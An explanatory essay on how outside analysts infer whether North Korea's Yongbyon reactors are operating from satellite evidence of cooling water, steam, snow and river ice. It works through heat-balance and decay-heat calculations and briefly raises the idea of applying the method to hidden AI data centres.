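# Judging whether Yongbyon's reactors are running from their cooling, and whether the method would work on hidden AI computing

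## Yongbyon's reactors and why outsiders ask whether they run

The Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center is North Korea's main nuclear complex. It lies on a bend of the Kuryong River, about 90 km north of Pyongyang, and is the country's only known source of plutonium, one of the two materials that can form the core of a nuclear weapon (the other is highly enriched uranium). Two of its reactors are cooled by water pumped from the river, which flows back out warmer. No international inspector has been on the site since April 2009, so outsiders judge whether the reactors are running mostly from satellite pictures. They look especially for traces of the cooling water, such as steam on a cold day or a stretch of river that stays open while the rest freezes.

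The same reasoning might apply to a data centre full of AI chips, which turns almost all the power it draws into heat and must get rid of that heat. Whether cooling could reveal a hidden data centre is a newer and much less tested question. Yongbyon is a good place to start, because analysts have tried the method for years on reactors there that they cannot visit.

### The three reactors

The most important of the three is the 5 MWe reactor, which has been the main source of North Korea's weapons plutonium. It is named for its nominal electrical output, five megawatts (MWe). Its heat output, measured in megawatts thermal (MWt), is several times larger. Its fuel is natural uranium metal, which needs no enrichment. Graphite blocks slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, and carbon dioxide gas carries off the heat. The reactor has operated since the 1980s, with interruptions that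 lasted years (Open Nuclear Network, 2026). Officially it is a small power station, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, still lists it under the name North Korea declared, the "5MW(e) Experimental Nuclear Power Plant".

North Korea began building two much larger reactors of the same family, one of 50 MWe at Yongbyon and one of 200 MWe at Taechon, but halted construction of both under a 1994 agreement with the United States. According to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), work on them has never restarted.

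Beside the 5 MWe reactor stands the Experimental Light Water Reactor, or ELWR (the IAEA calls it the LWR). It uses enriched uranium fuel, and ordinary water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. Burkhard and Bridges (2025), in *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, put its nominal power at 100 MWt. North Korea began building it in 2010 and has presented it as a source of electricity. In January 2024, North Korean leader Kim Jong Un told parliament that atomic and tidal power stations could end the country's power shortage. According to the IAEA, the reactor's commissioning began in October 2023. That December, after finding that the reactor was discharging warm water, the IAEA (2023) concluded that it had probably reached criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction. Outsiders know far less about this reactor than about its neighbour. North Korea has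 never declared it to the IAEA, and Open Nuclear Network describes its design and safety arrangements as largely unknown.

The third reactor, the IRT, is a small pool-type reactor that was used for research and making isotopes. The Soviet Union supplied it in the 1960s, and its nominal power after upgrades is about 8 MWt. The IAEA saw no sign that it operated in the year to August 2024, and it plays little part in the debate over whether Yongbyon is producing plutonium.

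Both river-cooled reactors depend on the same stretch of the Kuryong and on the dam and other works that control its level. Floods and ice have repeatedly damaged these works. Open Nuclear Network warns that the damage shows a supporting system is vulnerable, but does not establish that either reactor ever lost its cooling. Similar caution applies to looking for signs of operation in the river, because it also changes for reasons unrelated to the reactors.

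### Why running time matters

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron in a running reactor, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which is good weapons material. The longer the 5 MWe reactor runs, and the higher its power, the more plutonium its fuel holds. An outsider who knows how many days it ran can therefore begin to estimate how much plutonium North Korea could have.

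Running the reactor is only the first step in obtaining plutonium, because the plutonium is still locked inside the fuel. The operators have to shut the reactor down, unload the fuel, wait for the worst of its radioactivity to die away, and then dissolve it and separate the plutonium chemically. This last step is called reprocessing, and at Yongbyon it happens in the Radiochemical Laboratory. The period between loading fuel and unloading it is called an irradiation cycle. A long shutdown matters as much to outside observers as the operation before it, because that is when the operators can unload a batch of fuel.

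The IAEA looks for signs of activity at the laboratory by watching the steam plant that serves it. In 2021 the agency inferred that the laboratory had reprocessed spent fuel from mid-February to early July. *IAEA 'deeply troubled' by DPRK nuclear reactor development* (Global Issues, 2021) reported that this period of about five months suggested a full batch of spent fuel, since waste treatment or maintenance takes less time. In 2023 the steam plant ran only on and off from late June to late August, which the IAEA attributed to waste treatment or maintenance. By June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, was telling its board that reprocessing had likely resumed (UN News, 2025).

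The 5 MWe reactor also stops for reasons other than unloading fuel. Between August 2023 and August 2024, the IAEA counted eleven stops of a few days each and one longer stop of up to 26 days in late September and early October 2023. It judged this pattern consistent with earlier operating cycles. Monthly checks of the river could easily have missed all eleven short stops.

The ELWR's link to weapons is less direct. Like any nuclear reactor, it can produce plutonium in its fuel, which reprocessing can separate, as Grossi said in remarks quoted by Nuclear News' *IAEA director general* (2024). Its nominal heat output is well above the older reactor's, so it could in principle matter a good deal. But North Korea built the Radiochemical Laboratory for the 5 MWe reactor's metal fuel, and watching the river can't show whether North Korea can or would reprocess the ELWR's fuel there.

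### When inspectors were there

North Korea first accepted IAEA safeguards at Yongbyon in 1977, on the IRT reactor and on a critical assembly, a very low-power device for experiments. Safeguards are the visits, records, seals and cameras the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays where a state says it is. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but the agreement that opened all its nuclear material to inspection entered into force only in April 1992. Within a year, on 1 April 1993, the IAEA's board found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons.

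Since then inspectors have had two long stays:

- **November 1994 to December 2002.** They monitored a freeze at five facilities under the Agreed Framework, the 1994 deal between the United States and North Korea.
- **July 2007 to April 2009.** They monitored facilities that North Korea had shut down or sealed under an agreement from the Six Party Talks, which also included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

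The inspectors' first stay ended when monitoring at the site stopped at North Korea's request on 31 December 2002. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), dated the day before, described North Korea disabling the agency's containment and surveillance measures. The second stay ended when Pyongyang expelled the inspectors, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

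In both periods, the inspectors were there to confirm that the 5 MWe reactor was off, and they were never continuously present during normal operation. Analysts can therefore use these periods to learn what the site looks like from above when the reactor is known to be idle, but they can learn much less about what it looks like when the reactor is running. They have no such baseline for the ELWR, because its construction began after the last inspectors had left.

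### What the IAEA can do from outside

In August 2006 the IAEA's director general reported that the agency had been "unable to draw any conclusions" about North Korea's nuclear activities since the first expulsion of its inspectors at the end of 2002. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2007) repeated that sentence. The agency's reports now include several pages on individual buildings and estimate when a reactor started or stopped to within a few weeks.

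The IAEA's access has not improved since. It has a steady supply of commercial satellite images, which it buys with extra contributions from member states, and it uses open sources such as photographs published by North Korean state media. In its report of 28 August 2026, the agency combined the two to identify a new building at Yongbyon as a second uranium enrichment plant. It matched state media photographs of Kim's visit in June with satellite images taken during the building's construction, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. The agency also keeps a team ready to return if North Korea ever agrees.

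The IAEA wrote in 2024 that without access it cannot confirm the facilities' operational status or design, or the nature and purpose of the activities inside them. Its reports therefore rely on terms such as "indications", "consistent with" and "likely", which are best taken at face value. When the agency reports indications of the 5 MWe reactor's operation, "including the discharge of cooling water", it is inferring this from images, as it does for nearly every date it gives.

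### Who else is watching

The IAEA publishes a full report around August each year, and its director general gives brief updates in his statements to the board through the year. In between, most of the public detail comes from a handful of research groups. *38 North* is a project of the Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington. *Beyond Parallel* is the Korea programme of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also in Washington. The Institute for Science and International Security, where Burkhard and Bridges work, specialises in nuclear programmes and tends to go furthest in estimating quantities of material from observations. Open Nuclear Network is based in Vienna.

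Unlike the others, Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) can draw on a visit to Yongbyon. Siegfried Hecker, then its co-director and a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured the site in November 2010, more than a year after the inspectors left, and saw the ELWR in the first stage of construction. Among news outlets, NK Pro, a subscription service, analyses satellite images, while Daily NK, based in Seoul, relies on sources inside North Korea. The South Korean and US governments have their own reconnaissance satellites and other intelligence but make little of it public, usually a line or two in a briefing.

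The research groups are not fully independent of the IAEA or of one another, because they mostly buy the same kind of commercial imagery as the agency and read one another's work. Burkhard and Bridges, for instance, began their December 2025 update with Grossi's statement from the previous month that the ELWR had likely been shut down since early August, then reported that the absence of water discharge in their own images was consistent with it. This is a useful check on whether the agency read its images properly, but it does not test whether an absence of discharge really means a reactor is shut down, because both sides assume that it does.

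### The two reactors in late 2026

The most recent official account is Grossi's statement to the IAEA's board on 18 November 2026, quoted at length in Birchall (2026), *UN Nuclear Watchdog Voices "Serious Concern" As North Korea Expands Uranium Enrichment*. Grossi said the 5 MWe reactor "likely continues to operate in its seventh irradiation cycle". It was already in that cycle in June 2025, so the same fuel had been in the reactor for at least seventeen months. The newer reactor, the ELWR, had been operating since the end of April 2026 after a shutdown. Combined with his statement a year earlier, this means the shutdown lasted nearly nine months, from early August 2025. Grossi gave no reason for it in either statement.

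According to ThePrint, Grossi told a news conference in Seoul on 15 April 2026 that activity had risen rapidly at several Yongbyon facilities, including the ELWR, and named the operation of a light water reactor as one sign of North Korea's growing capability. But by his November account, that reactor was still about two weeks from restarting. He may have been referring to its whole record since 2023 or to preparations for the restart, or the agency may have settled on the date later. Even the most careful of the observers can use the word "operation" loosely, so the dates in a written statement deserve more weight than a remark to the press.

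In December 2026, *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (Zwirko, 2026) reported from satellite images that North Korea had started building a large new facility right next to the older reactor. The article linked the construction to Kim's call for more "nuclear materials".

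## How much heat the reactors must put into the river

Outsiders can judge a reactor from its river only because a running reactor has to shed heat as fast as its fuel makes it. Some of the energy leaves as electricity, and at Yongbyon nearly all the rest ends up in the Kuryong River. The reactor's power and the flow of water determine how much the water warms. Outsiders know the power of both reactors roughly but hardly know the flows at all, so the river is much better evidence that a reactor is running than of how much power it is producing.

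### From the fuel to the river in the 5 MWe reactor

The 5 MWe reactor holds about 8,000 rods of uranium metal in channels that run through a stack of graphite. Four blowers push carbon dioxide through the channels, where it absorbs heat from the rods, and then into four steam generators, where it boils water. The steam spins a turbine and then enters a condenser, where cold river water flowing through tubes turns it back into liquid and carries away the heat the turbine couldn't convert.

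The numbers of rods, blowers and steam generators come from *An Analysis of Magnox Type Gas-cooled Reactors*, in which Ko and Shin of the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control in South Korea compare the reactor with the British family that North Korea copied. They give a heat output of 25 MWt and an electrical output of 5 MWe, so four-fifths of the heat is waste even when the turbine runs at its nominal output.

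Some figures in their design table look doubtful. It gives the core as 0.6 metres across and 0.8 metres high, which is less than a tenth of the volume of the 50 tonnes of uranium it also lists. It lists 600 tonnes of graphite, while the Institute for Science and International Security (2014) gives 300 tonnes for the core, though some of the difference could be graphite surrounding the core. The power figure looks sounder. *Nuclear Safety Under Strain*, the Open Nuclear Network report (Shin, Bergner and colleagues, 2026), puts it at about 20–25 MWt, though this is also an estimate.

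Until 2008 most of the waste heat went into the air. According to 38 North's *Nuclear Safety Problems at North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility?* (2014), hot water from the reactor's secondary system flowed to a cooling tower, cooled there and recirculated. The tower also handled the steam and hot water from the turbines. Removing 25 MW by evaporation takes about 10 kg of water a second, which makes a conspicuous plume on a cool day. North Korea blew up the tower in June 2008 as part of the Six Party agreement and never rebuilt it. Instead, in mid-2013, it connected the old tower pipes to new ones it was laying for the ELWR, and added another pipe that carries steam and hot water from the turbines straight to the river.

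The demolition is well documented, but the account of the 2013 pipework is 38 North's interpretation of satellite images. Taken literally, it means that the plant discards the purified water from its boilers, which a conventional power station would reuse. The plant may do this, or the pipe may carry only river water that has passed through a condenser, but the heat reaches the river in both cases.

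### The ELWR's three loops

The 100 MWt figure for the ELWR comes from the North Korean officials who showed Hecker's delegation the building site in 2010. Hecker used it to calculate an electrical output of 25–30 MWe, based on the efficiency he would expect of such a plant. Shin and colleagues describe the usual view, that the ELWR is a small pressurised-water reactor, as the leading assessment but not a verified one. They also mention a report that some European intelligence assessments had considered a design cooled by ordinary water but using graphite to slow the neutrons.

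The heat is usually thought to pass through three loops. Water in a sealed primary loop runs through the core under enough pressure to stop it boiling. In a steam generator, it heats water in a sealed secondary loop, which boils into steam that drives the turbine and then condenses. The third loop is open, but its water never touches the fuel in normal operation. Pumps draw this water from the river, send it through the condenser and return it warm.

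38 North's *North Korea's Experimental Light Water Reactor* traced this open loop using more than 170 satellite images from 2012 to 2019, some of which showed the pipes and trenches during construction. It placed the main outlet at a white riverside building, probably a pump house, 65 metres from the turbine hall. It also found a secondary outlet farther downstream, where a waste-water pipe from a support building also ends.

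Ha, Hwang and Koh (2024), in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of Yongbyon Experimental Light Water Reactor (ELWR)*, reviewed more than 318 images and seem to treat the pump house as the intake for river water rather than the outlet. They traced the very large flow that began in October 2023 to a different pipe, which leads from the reactor's auxiliary building. They could not say exactly which process the water came from because they did not know the reactor's internal layout.

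A trench in a satellite image shows where a pipe lies but not which way its water flows. The same problem came up at the 5 MWe reactor in 2018, after North Korea built a new pump house there. In June, 38 North (2018) saw what looked like two bodies of water mixing near the pump house and suggested that it was a new outfall, replacing the visible pipe that had revealed when the reactor was running. A month later, water was coming out of the old pipe again. In August, 38 North acknowledged in *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2018) that the mixing might only have been still water from a dredged channel meeting the muddier river.

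### How much warmer the water gets

The heat balance for water flowing through a condenser is:

ΔT = P / (ρ c Q)

Here ΔT is the water's temperature rise in degrees Celsius, P is the heat going into the water in watts, and Q is the flow in cubic metres a second. The density of water, ρ, is 1,000 kg per cubic metre, and its specific heat, c, is about 4,190 joules per kilogram per degree. Each megawatt of heat therefore warms a flow of one cubic metre a second by about 0.24 °C.

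If the 5 MWe reactor puts 25 MW of heat into one cubic metre of water a second, the water warms by about 6 °C. The 25 MW is an estimate with some backing. The flow is an assumption, since none of the image studies above gives a pump rate, but a detail in 38 North's 2014 article suggests it is plausible. Floods in July 2013 buried the reactor's water intake in sand, and the operators apparently ran the reactor for four or five months on two or three temporary pipes from a pond 25 metres away. If the pipes were half a metre wide and the water moved at two metres a second, they would have carried between 0.8 and 1.2 cubic metres a second in total. The width and speed are guesses too, and pipes half as wide would carry only a quarter as much.

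Farther downstream, the warm water mixes with the rest of the river, so the temperature rise depends on the flow of the whole Kuryong. The table below assumes 5 cubic metres a second when the river is low and 500 when it is high. The Korea Water Resources Association gives the coefficient of river regime, the ratio of a river's highest flow to its lowest, as 100 to 700 for rivers in South Korea. A hundredfold range is therefore at the cautious end, although the Kuryong lies farther north and has dams on it.

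| Case | Heat into the water | Rise in 1 m³/s | Rise after mixing, low river (5 m³/s) | Rise after mixing, high river (500 m³/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MWe reactor, turbine at nominal output | 20 MW | 4.8 °C | 1.0 °C | 0.01 °C |
| 5 MWe reactor, turbine idle | 25 MW | 6.0 °C | 1.2 °C | 0.01 °C |
| ELWR, turbine at nominal output | 70–75 MW | 17–18 °C | 3.3–3.6 °C | 0.03–0.04 °C |
| ELWR, turbine idle | 100 MW | 24 °C | 4.8 °C | 0.05 °C |

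A rise of 17 °C or more would be large for a power station, because a hot condenser reduces the turbine's output, so the ELWR's pumps probably move more than one cubic metre of water a second. At two or three cubic metres a second, the rise would be roughly 6 to 9 °C.

When the river is high, neither reactor changes the river's average temperature enough to stand out from ordinary daily variation. Analysts therefore have to look near the outfall, where the discharge is still a separate plume, and they have the best chance in the cold, dry months when the river is low.

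Working back from temperature to power is much harder. In a thermal image from 24 December 2023, Ha and colleagues found the river surface near the ELWR's outfall about 6 °C warmer than upstream. That warming fits 25 MW heating one cubic metre of water a second, or the reactor's full 70–75 MW heating about three. If the discharge mixed with river water before the measurement, the true power would be higher for a given flow.

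Still, even a rough balance can narrow the possibilities. Ha and colleagues thought the warm water might come from a hot functional test, in which the operators heat the primary loop with its own pumps before starting the chain reaction. In a reactor this size those pumps might supply 2 MW (an assumed figure), which would warm a flow of one cubic metre a second by only half a degree. For a 6 °C rise, the flow would have to be just 80 litres a second, which is hard to reconcile with the "very large amount of water" they saw leaving the pipe. If the temperature rise and the large flow are both right, it is more likely that the reactor had already started.

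### How much ice the heat can melt

Melting a kilogram of ice at 0 °C takes about 334,000 joules, so 25 megawatts of heat can melt at most 75 kg of ice a second, or about 6,500 tonnes a day. That is enough to melt about seven hectares of ice 10 cm thick each day.

Real melting is slower, because part of the heat warms water that flows away downstream and open water loses heat quickly to cold air. After a few days of steady frost, the area of river the reactor can keep open is the more useful number. If open water loses 300 watts per square metre, a plausible value for a day well below freezing, 25 MW can keep about eight hectares clear, or a stretch 100 metres wide and 800 metres long. The ELWR at full power could keep about three times that area open. On a windier or colder day the loss per square metre could easily double, which would halve the open area without any change at the reactor.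 Fast-moving water can also stay open without heat from a reactor.

### Decay heat after a shutdown

When operators stop the chain reaction, the fuel goes on producing heat, because the fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive. The standard approximation, named after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, is:

P(t) = 0.0622 P₀ [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P(t) is the decay heat at time t after shutdown, P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, and T is how long it had run, with t and T in seconds. The formula is accurate enough for estimates like these, but not for safety engineering.

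A reactor that has run for a year gives off about 1 per cent of its former power an hour after shutdown, roughly 0.4 per cent after a day and about 0.1 per cent after a month. For the 5 MWe reactor, running at 25 MWt before shutdown, this means 110 kW after a day and 33 kW after a month. In a flow of one cubic metre a second, 110 kW would warm the water by less than 0.03°C.

On 31 July 2018, a weak flow was coming from the 5 MWe reactor's old outfall pipe. 38 North took it to mean that the reactor was probably off and the operators were dumping leftover heat, and it read another minor flow the same way that November. 38 North had last noted steam from the generator building in February. If the reactor stopped at about that time, its decay heat by the end of July was around 13 kW, which half a litre of water a second, warmed by 6 °C, would carry away.

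A trickle that small would be very hard to see from orbit, so the pipe was probably discharging far more water than the leftover heat required. 38 North could still be right about the reactor. Operators may keep a pump running at a fixed rate because that is simpler than matching the flow to the heat, and they may have other reasons to drain or flush the system. But a weak outflow months after a shutdown is poor evidence of what is happening in the core, except that it makes full power unlikely. Temperature is a better test, because by then the decay heat is too small to warm a sizeable flow noticeably.

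In 2019, water ran from the ELWR's secondary outlet for at least three months, strongly enough to destroy part of a riverside road. 38 North considered whether this might be cooling after an earlier test at power, and thought it unlikely because the main outlet showed no discharge. The heat balance supports that conclusion, and doesn't depend on which outlet is which. Even after a year at full power, the ELWR's decay heat a month later would be about 130 kW, and five litres of water a second would be plenty to remove it. A flow that washes out a road must have had some other purpose, and 38 North's preferred explanation, testing or flushing the pipes, is sensible.

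### Which signs have to appear

Heat is the only sign of operation that doesn't depend on other conditions. If either reactor is running at steady power, all of that power except what it turns into electricity must continuously leave the site as heat, and the river is the only place analysts have identified that can take so much. So water must reach the intake, pumps must run and warm water must come out somewhere. If the cooling of the 5 MWe reactor failed, its carbon dioxide coolant would quickly heat up and, according to 38 North, the graphite could catch fire, so the operators can't turn the water off for a day to hide from a satellite.

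Gaps in the outflow are more informative than they first seem, because a reactor at 25 MW has nowhere to store a day's heat. That much heat would warm a pond of 10,000 cubic metres by about 2 °C every hour. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2021) reported water coming out of the 5 MWe reactor's outfall in late August and early September 2021, none visible on 1 October, and water again on 2 October. It added that intermittent discharge is not uncommon when the reactor is operating. If the gap was real, either the water left by another route, perhaps through the pipes that connect to the ELWR's system, or the reactor had stopped or was running at very low power that day. A brief stop is plausible, since the IAEA counted eleven stops of a few days each in 2023–24.

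The intake is also worth watching, because a reactor cannot run for long without water. Floods in August 2020 breached the dam that holds back the reactors' shared reservoir, and the water fell far enough to expose the intakes. The reactors were apparently not operating at the time, but Shin and colleagues cite an assessment that the existing pumps could not have supplied cooling water at that level. An exposed intake doesn't prove that a reactor is shut down, though, because the temporary pipes of 2013 show that the operators can improvise a supply.

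All the other signs depend on further conditions. Vapour over the outfall needs cold air, and an open channel through ice needs a frozen river. Melted snow on a roof needs a recent snowfall, and the tiny amount of heat that leaks from the building to melt it depends as much on insulation as on the reactor. All of these signs also depend on the reactor's power. At a tenth of its nominal output, the 5 MWe reactor would warm one cubic metre a second by about 0.6 °C and keep less than a hectare of river free of ice under the frost assumed above.

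Turbine activity is the least dependable sign that a reactor is running, because a reactor can make plutonium without generating electricity. Idling the turbine raises the heat the 5 MWe reactor puts into the river by 5 MW, or a quarter, while steam around the turbine building may disappear. Steam there can also mean either that the reactor is running or that it is shutting down. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) took steam from that building in December 2025, together with hot water at the outfall, as a sign that the reactor was operating. After a similar release in February 2014, the outfall looked cold a few days later, and 38 North thought the turbines might have been letting off their remaining steam before a shutdown.

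## Water, steam, snow and ice in visible images

Outsiders rely mostly on ordinary satellite images, taken in reflected sunlight. In the sharpest commercial images, a pixel covers about 30 to 50 centimetres of ground, so an analyst can make out a truck, a pipe trench or a stream of water a metre or two wide. These images don't show temperatures or flow rates, so analysts look for the visible effects of heat and moving water. They check the outfall for running water and foam, the turbine hall for steam, the roofs and banks for melted snow, and in a hard winter the river for unfrozen stretches.

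Analysts nearly always compare an image with earlier ones of the same spot, because the site has many drains, ditches and heated buildings unrelated to the reactors.

### Water and foam at the outfall

Analysts rely on outflow more than on any other sign, because a reactor at steady power needs cooling water around the clock. Where a pipe ends above the river, the water runs down the bank and shows as a pale streak with white foam. In 38 North's *More Evidence That North Korea Has Restarted Its 5 MWe Reactor* (2013), Nick Hansen attributed the foam to hot water reaching the riverbank. But water tumbling down a bank traps air at any temperature, so foam is evidence of a strong flow, not of heat. On 10 June 2013, white foam also marked a new outlet at the ELWR, about ten years before that reactor started. 38 North later suggested that the operators had been testing or flushing the new pipes.

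Operators may run pumps while a reactor is off to test them after repairs, flush silt out of pipes or remove the remaining heat from the fuel after a shutdown. At the ELWR, waste water from another building also shares an outlet with the river cooling loop.

Floods can also hide a running reactor's outflow. A flood in mid-July 2013 covered the end of the 5 MWe reactor's drainpipe. In August 2020 the Kuryong rose over the bases of both pump houses and submerged the whole dam, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Center* (2020). The rainy weather that causes floods also brings cloud. According to 38 North's *Update on Yongbyon* (2018), cloud covered most of one image from late August 2018, though the river was clearly visible spilling over the dam. Summer is therefore the worst season for watching the reactors, and the 5 MWe reactor's restarts of 2013 and 2021 both came in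 summer.

Coarse images can miss a flow. In *North Korea's ELWR Now Appears Operating*, Lewis and Schmerler list two images of the ELWR's outfall from 4 October 2023. The one from Maxar, which sells very sharp images, showed water, but the one from a Planet Dove satellite, whose pixels cover about three metres, did not. The simpler explanation is that a modest stream was too narrow for the Dove to show. The operators may instead have switched the pumps on between the two pictures, since even a Maxar image showed no water on 7 October.

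### Steam from the turbine hall

A pump moving cold river water can produce outflow but not steam, so a white plume over the 5 MWe reactor's turbine hall is better evidence of heat than foam is. But the steam is intermittent. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Increased Activity at the Yongbyon Nuclear Site* reports two columns of steam beside the reactor on 31 August 2013, but none in two images from that November and December, although water was still flowing. *Evidence that the Yongbyon 5 Megawatt-Electric Reactor Remains Operational* (2018), by the Institute's David Albright and Sarah Burkhard, reports steam on 17 January 2018 and none on 30 January.

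A reactor can be running without a visible plume. The operators may vent steam only at certain stages, such as while they bring the generators on line, or they may be running the reactor with the turbines idle. A plume also evaporates sooner in warm, dry air than on a winter morning, so a summer image taken at the wrong moment can easily miss it.

Steam without a running reactor is less common, but operators may vent the steam left in the system as they shut down. A building can also receive steam from elsewhere for heating. When 38 North saw a plume but no outflow in February 2018, it said the plume might be unrelated to the reactor, though it thought this less likely.

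### Snow on roofs and banks

A snowfall covers every roof on the site equally at about the same time. The first roofs to lose the snow are usually warm or sunny. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Center* (2022) used an overnight snowfall to judge that the 5 MWe reactor and the uranium enrichment plant were still operating.

Melted snow is better evidence of activity when some nearby roofs stay white. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Center* (2022) reported that snow had melted on the reactor building, the turbine hall and several support buildings, but not on the spent fuel store. 38 North inferred that little was going on inside the store and that the operators weren't yet preparing to unload the reactor. On 31 January 2025, snow was melting on the store's roof too, which 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) attributed to heat from fuel that the operators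 had probably unloaded the previous autumn.

That explanation is plausible, but even a full core would by then have been giving off only about 10 to 20 kW, roughly as much as a household boiler. If that much heat can show on a roof, ordinary heating can produce the same sign.

Analysts have also been cautious about interpreting missing or melting snow on other buildings. In December 2018 the two centrifuge halls had no snow on them, but 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facilities* (2019) noted that the snowfall had been light and that the sun might have cleared it. In the winter of 2025–26 snow was melting on the roof of a new building that analysts suspected was for enrichment. Jacob Bogle, a private imagery analyst quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Satellite imagery reveals increased activity at North Korean nuclear complex* (2026), took this as a sign that the building had electricity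 and that interior work was continuing, not that the plant was operating.

Insulation can keep snow on the roof of a reactor that is running. Between April and August 2025, while the 5 MWe reactor was running, North Korea resealed or replaced its roof and painted its walls. Chung argued in *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor* that the work was meant to defeat thermal imaging. North Korea may instead have been repairing an old building, but either way, images of the roof from before 2025 are no longer a fair comparison for images taken since the work.

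Water discharged onto the riverbank can clear snow even if a reactor hasn't warmed it. River water in winter is at or slightly above freezing, and a steady stream of it will wash away or melt the snow it touches. A bare patch around an outfall therefore confirms that water is flowing there, but the patch would have to extend well beyond the splash to show that the water is warm.

### Open water in a frozen river

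In January 2017, ice on the Kuryong helped to reveal a restart of the 5 MWe reactor. The reactor had been idle while the operators unloaded its fuel for reprocessing, and by 18 January analysts saw signs of preparations to restart it. An image from 22 January showed most of the river frozen, with a plume of open water stretching downstream from the reactor's outfall. Liu and Bermudez concluded in *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* that the reactor was very likely operating. They added that its power could not be estimated without knowing the temperature rise or the flow, "although it may be considerable".

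The case for operation was fairly strong. A pump that returns unheated river water can keep a hole open in the ice at the pipe's end by stirring the surface, but it adds almost no heat, so the water should freeze again a short way downstream. A long plume of open water is much harder to produce without a source of heat.

The current can keep a channel free of ice without heat from the reactor where the river is fast or shallow, or where water pours through the dam's sluice. An analyst can check for this by looking at images of the same stretch in an equally cold spell when the reactor was off. Such images should exist for the early months of 2019, 2020 and 2021, because the IAEA saw no sign of operation between early December 2018 and July 2021.

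Since October 2023, the reactors' positions along the Kuryong have further complicated interpretation. The river flows south past the 5 MWe reactor and then the ELWR, so some of the heat keeping the water open beside the ELWR may come from the older reactor. Ice near the older reactor's own outfall is easier to interpret.

### How the 5 MWe reactor's outfall changed

The buried drainpipe that took over from the cooling tower in 2013 emptied onto the open riverbank, where satellites could see its outlet. Images from late July, after the flood had gone down, showed no discharge. By 25 August there was possibly a trickle. On 31 August there was a little foam at the outlet, and steam was rising from the turbine building. 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013) interpreted the steam as a sign that the reactor was in or nearing operation. On 19 September there was much more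 foam, and 38 North concluded that the reactor was running and its generators were producing power.

The order of events was stronger evidence of a restart than any single image. A flow that grows over less than four weeks, starting at about the time steam appears, looks more like a plant coming up to power than a pump test. South Korea's defence ministry would not call the restart certain. Its spokesman asked whether there would be "smoke from an unlit chimney", according to the South China Morning Post's *Signs of activity at North Korea's mothballed Yongbyon nuclear reactor*.

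Over the following winter, images still showed water flowing out but no longer showed steam. An image from 7 April 2014 again showed only outflow. In *Monitoring Activity at Yongbyon Nuclear Site*, Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini (2014) concluded that the operators were either testing or running the reactor, but called this an assessment because they could see no steam.

That autumn both signs disappeared for about ten weeks, which 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2014) interpreted as a shutdown longer than routine maintenance would require. An image from 28 October also showed a new trench running north from the discharge pipe, under a bridge, towards the fuel fabrication area. 38 North suspected that North Korea meant to send the hot water elsewhere to remove the sign that had revealed the 2013 restart. But The Diplomat's *North Korea's Yongbyon Reactor Could Be Back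 Up and Running* (2015) reported an assessment that found a stream of warm water coming from the same pipe as before, and the plume of January 2017 also started at the reactor's usual outlet.

The outflow became hard to see over the following year. Images from 17 and 25 February 2018 showed steam over the turbine hall and melted ice on the river, but no discharge. 38 North hadn't seen any discharge during the previous year either, although it had noticed steam a few times. It inferred that North Korea had probably extended the pipe into the river, either to hide the discharge or to stop the splashing water from eroding the bank. Albright and Burkhard thought an image from 17 January showed hot water melting snow at the discharge pipe. Both accounts can be true, since water from an outlet just under the surface could still warm the edge of the bank.

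A new dam, rather than concealment, may have put the outlet underwater. In late 2017 North Korea was building one just downstream to hold the water at a steady depth for both reactors. A higher water level would have covered a low-lying pipe, as the flood did in 2013. But the dam can't explain the months before it was built, so a longer pipe is still the better explanation for most of 2017. In either case, the clearest summer sign that the reactor was running was gone, though steam and melted ice could still reveal it in winter.

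North Korea then began digging up the riverbank. By 30 March 2018 there was a large excavation beside the outfall and no steam, and 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Research Center* (2018) suggested the reactor might have shut down. The Institute for Science and International Security's *North Korea Continues Expanding its Reactor Capability for Making Plutonium* also reported a sandbank, new since January, reaching well out into the river by the discharge pipe. Over the summer a new pump house seemed ready to replace the old outlet, but then a weak flow appeared from the old pipe again. The flow had stopped by 27 August.

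Spoil from dredging blocked about half of the channel to the new pump house in August and nearly all of it by November, and 38 North reasoned that the modified system probably wasn't working. The blockage is good evidence that the new pump house wasn't working, but weaker evidence that the reactor was shut down, because the reactor still had its old pipe and the IAEA's dates imply that there were indications of operation until early December.

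In 2021 the outfall changed again, and the pipe now emptied into a new channel that led to the river. This let analysts see the discharge in midsummer, without the help of ice or snow. An image from 25 August showed water running into the channel, and 38 North judged that the reactor had probably restarted. The IAEA had already reached that judgement. The Korea Times (2021) quoted the IAEA's report as dating the first indications, including cooling-water discharge, to early July.

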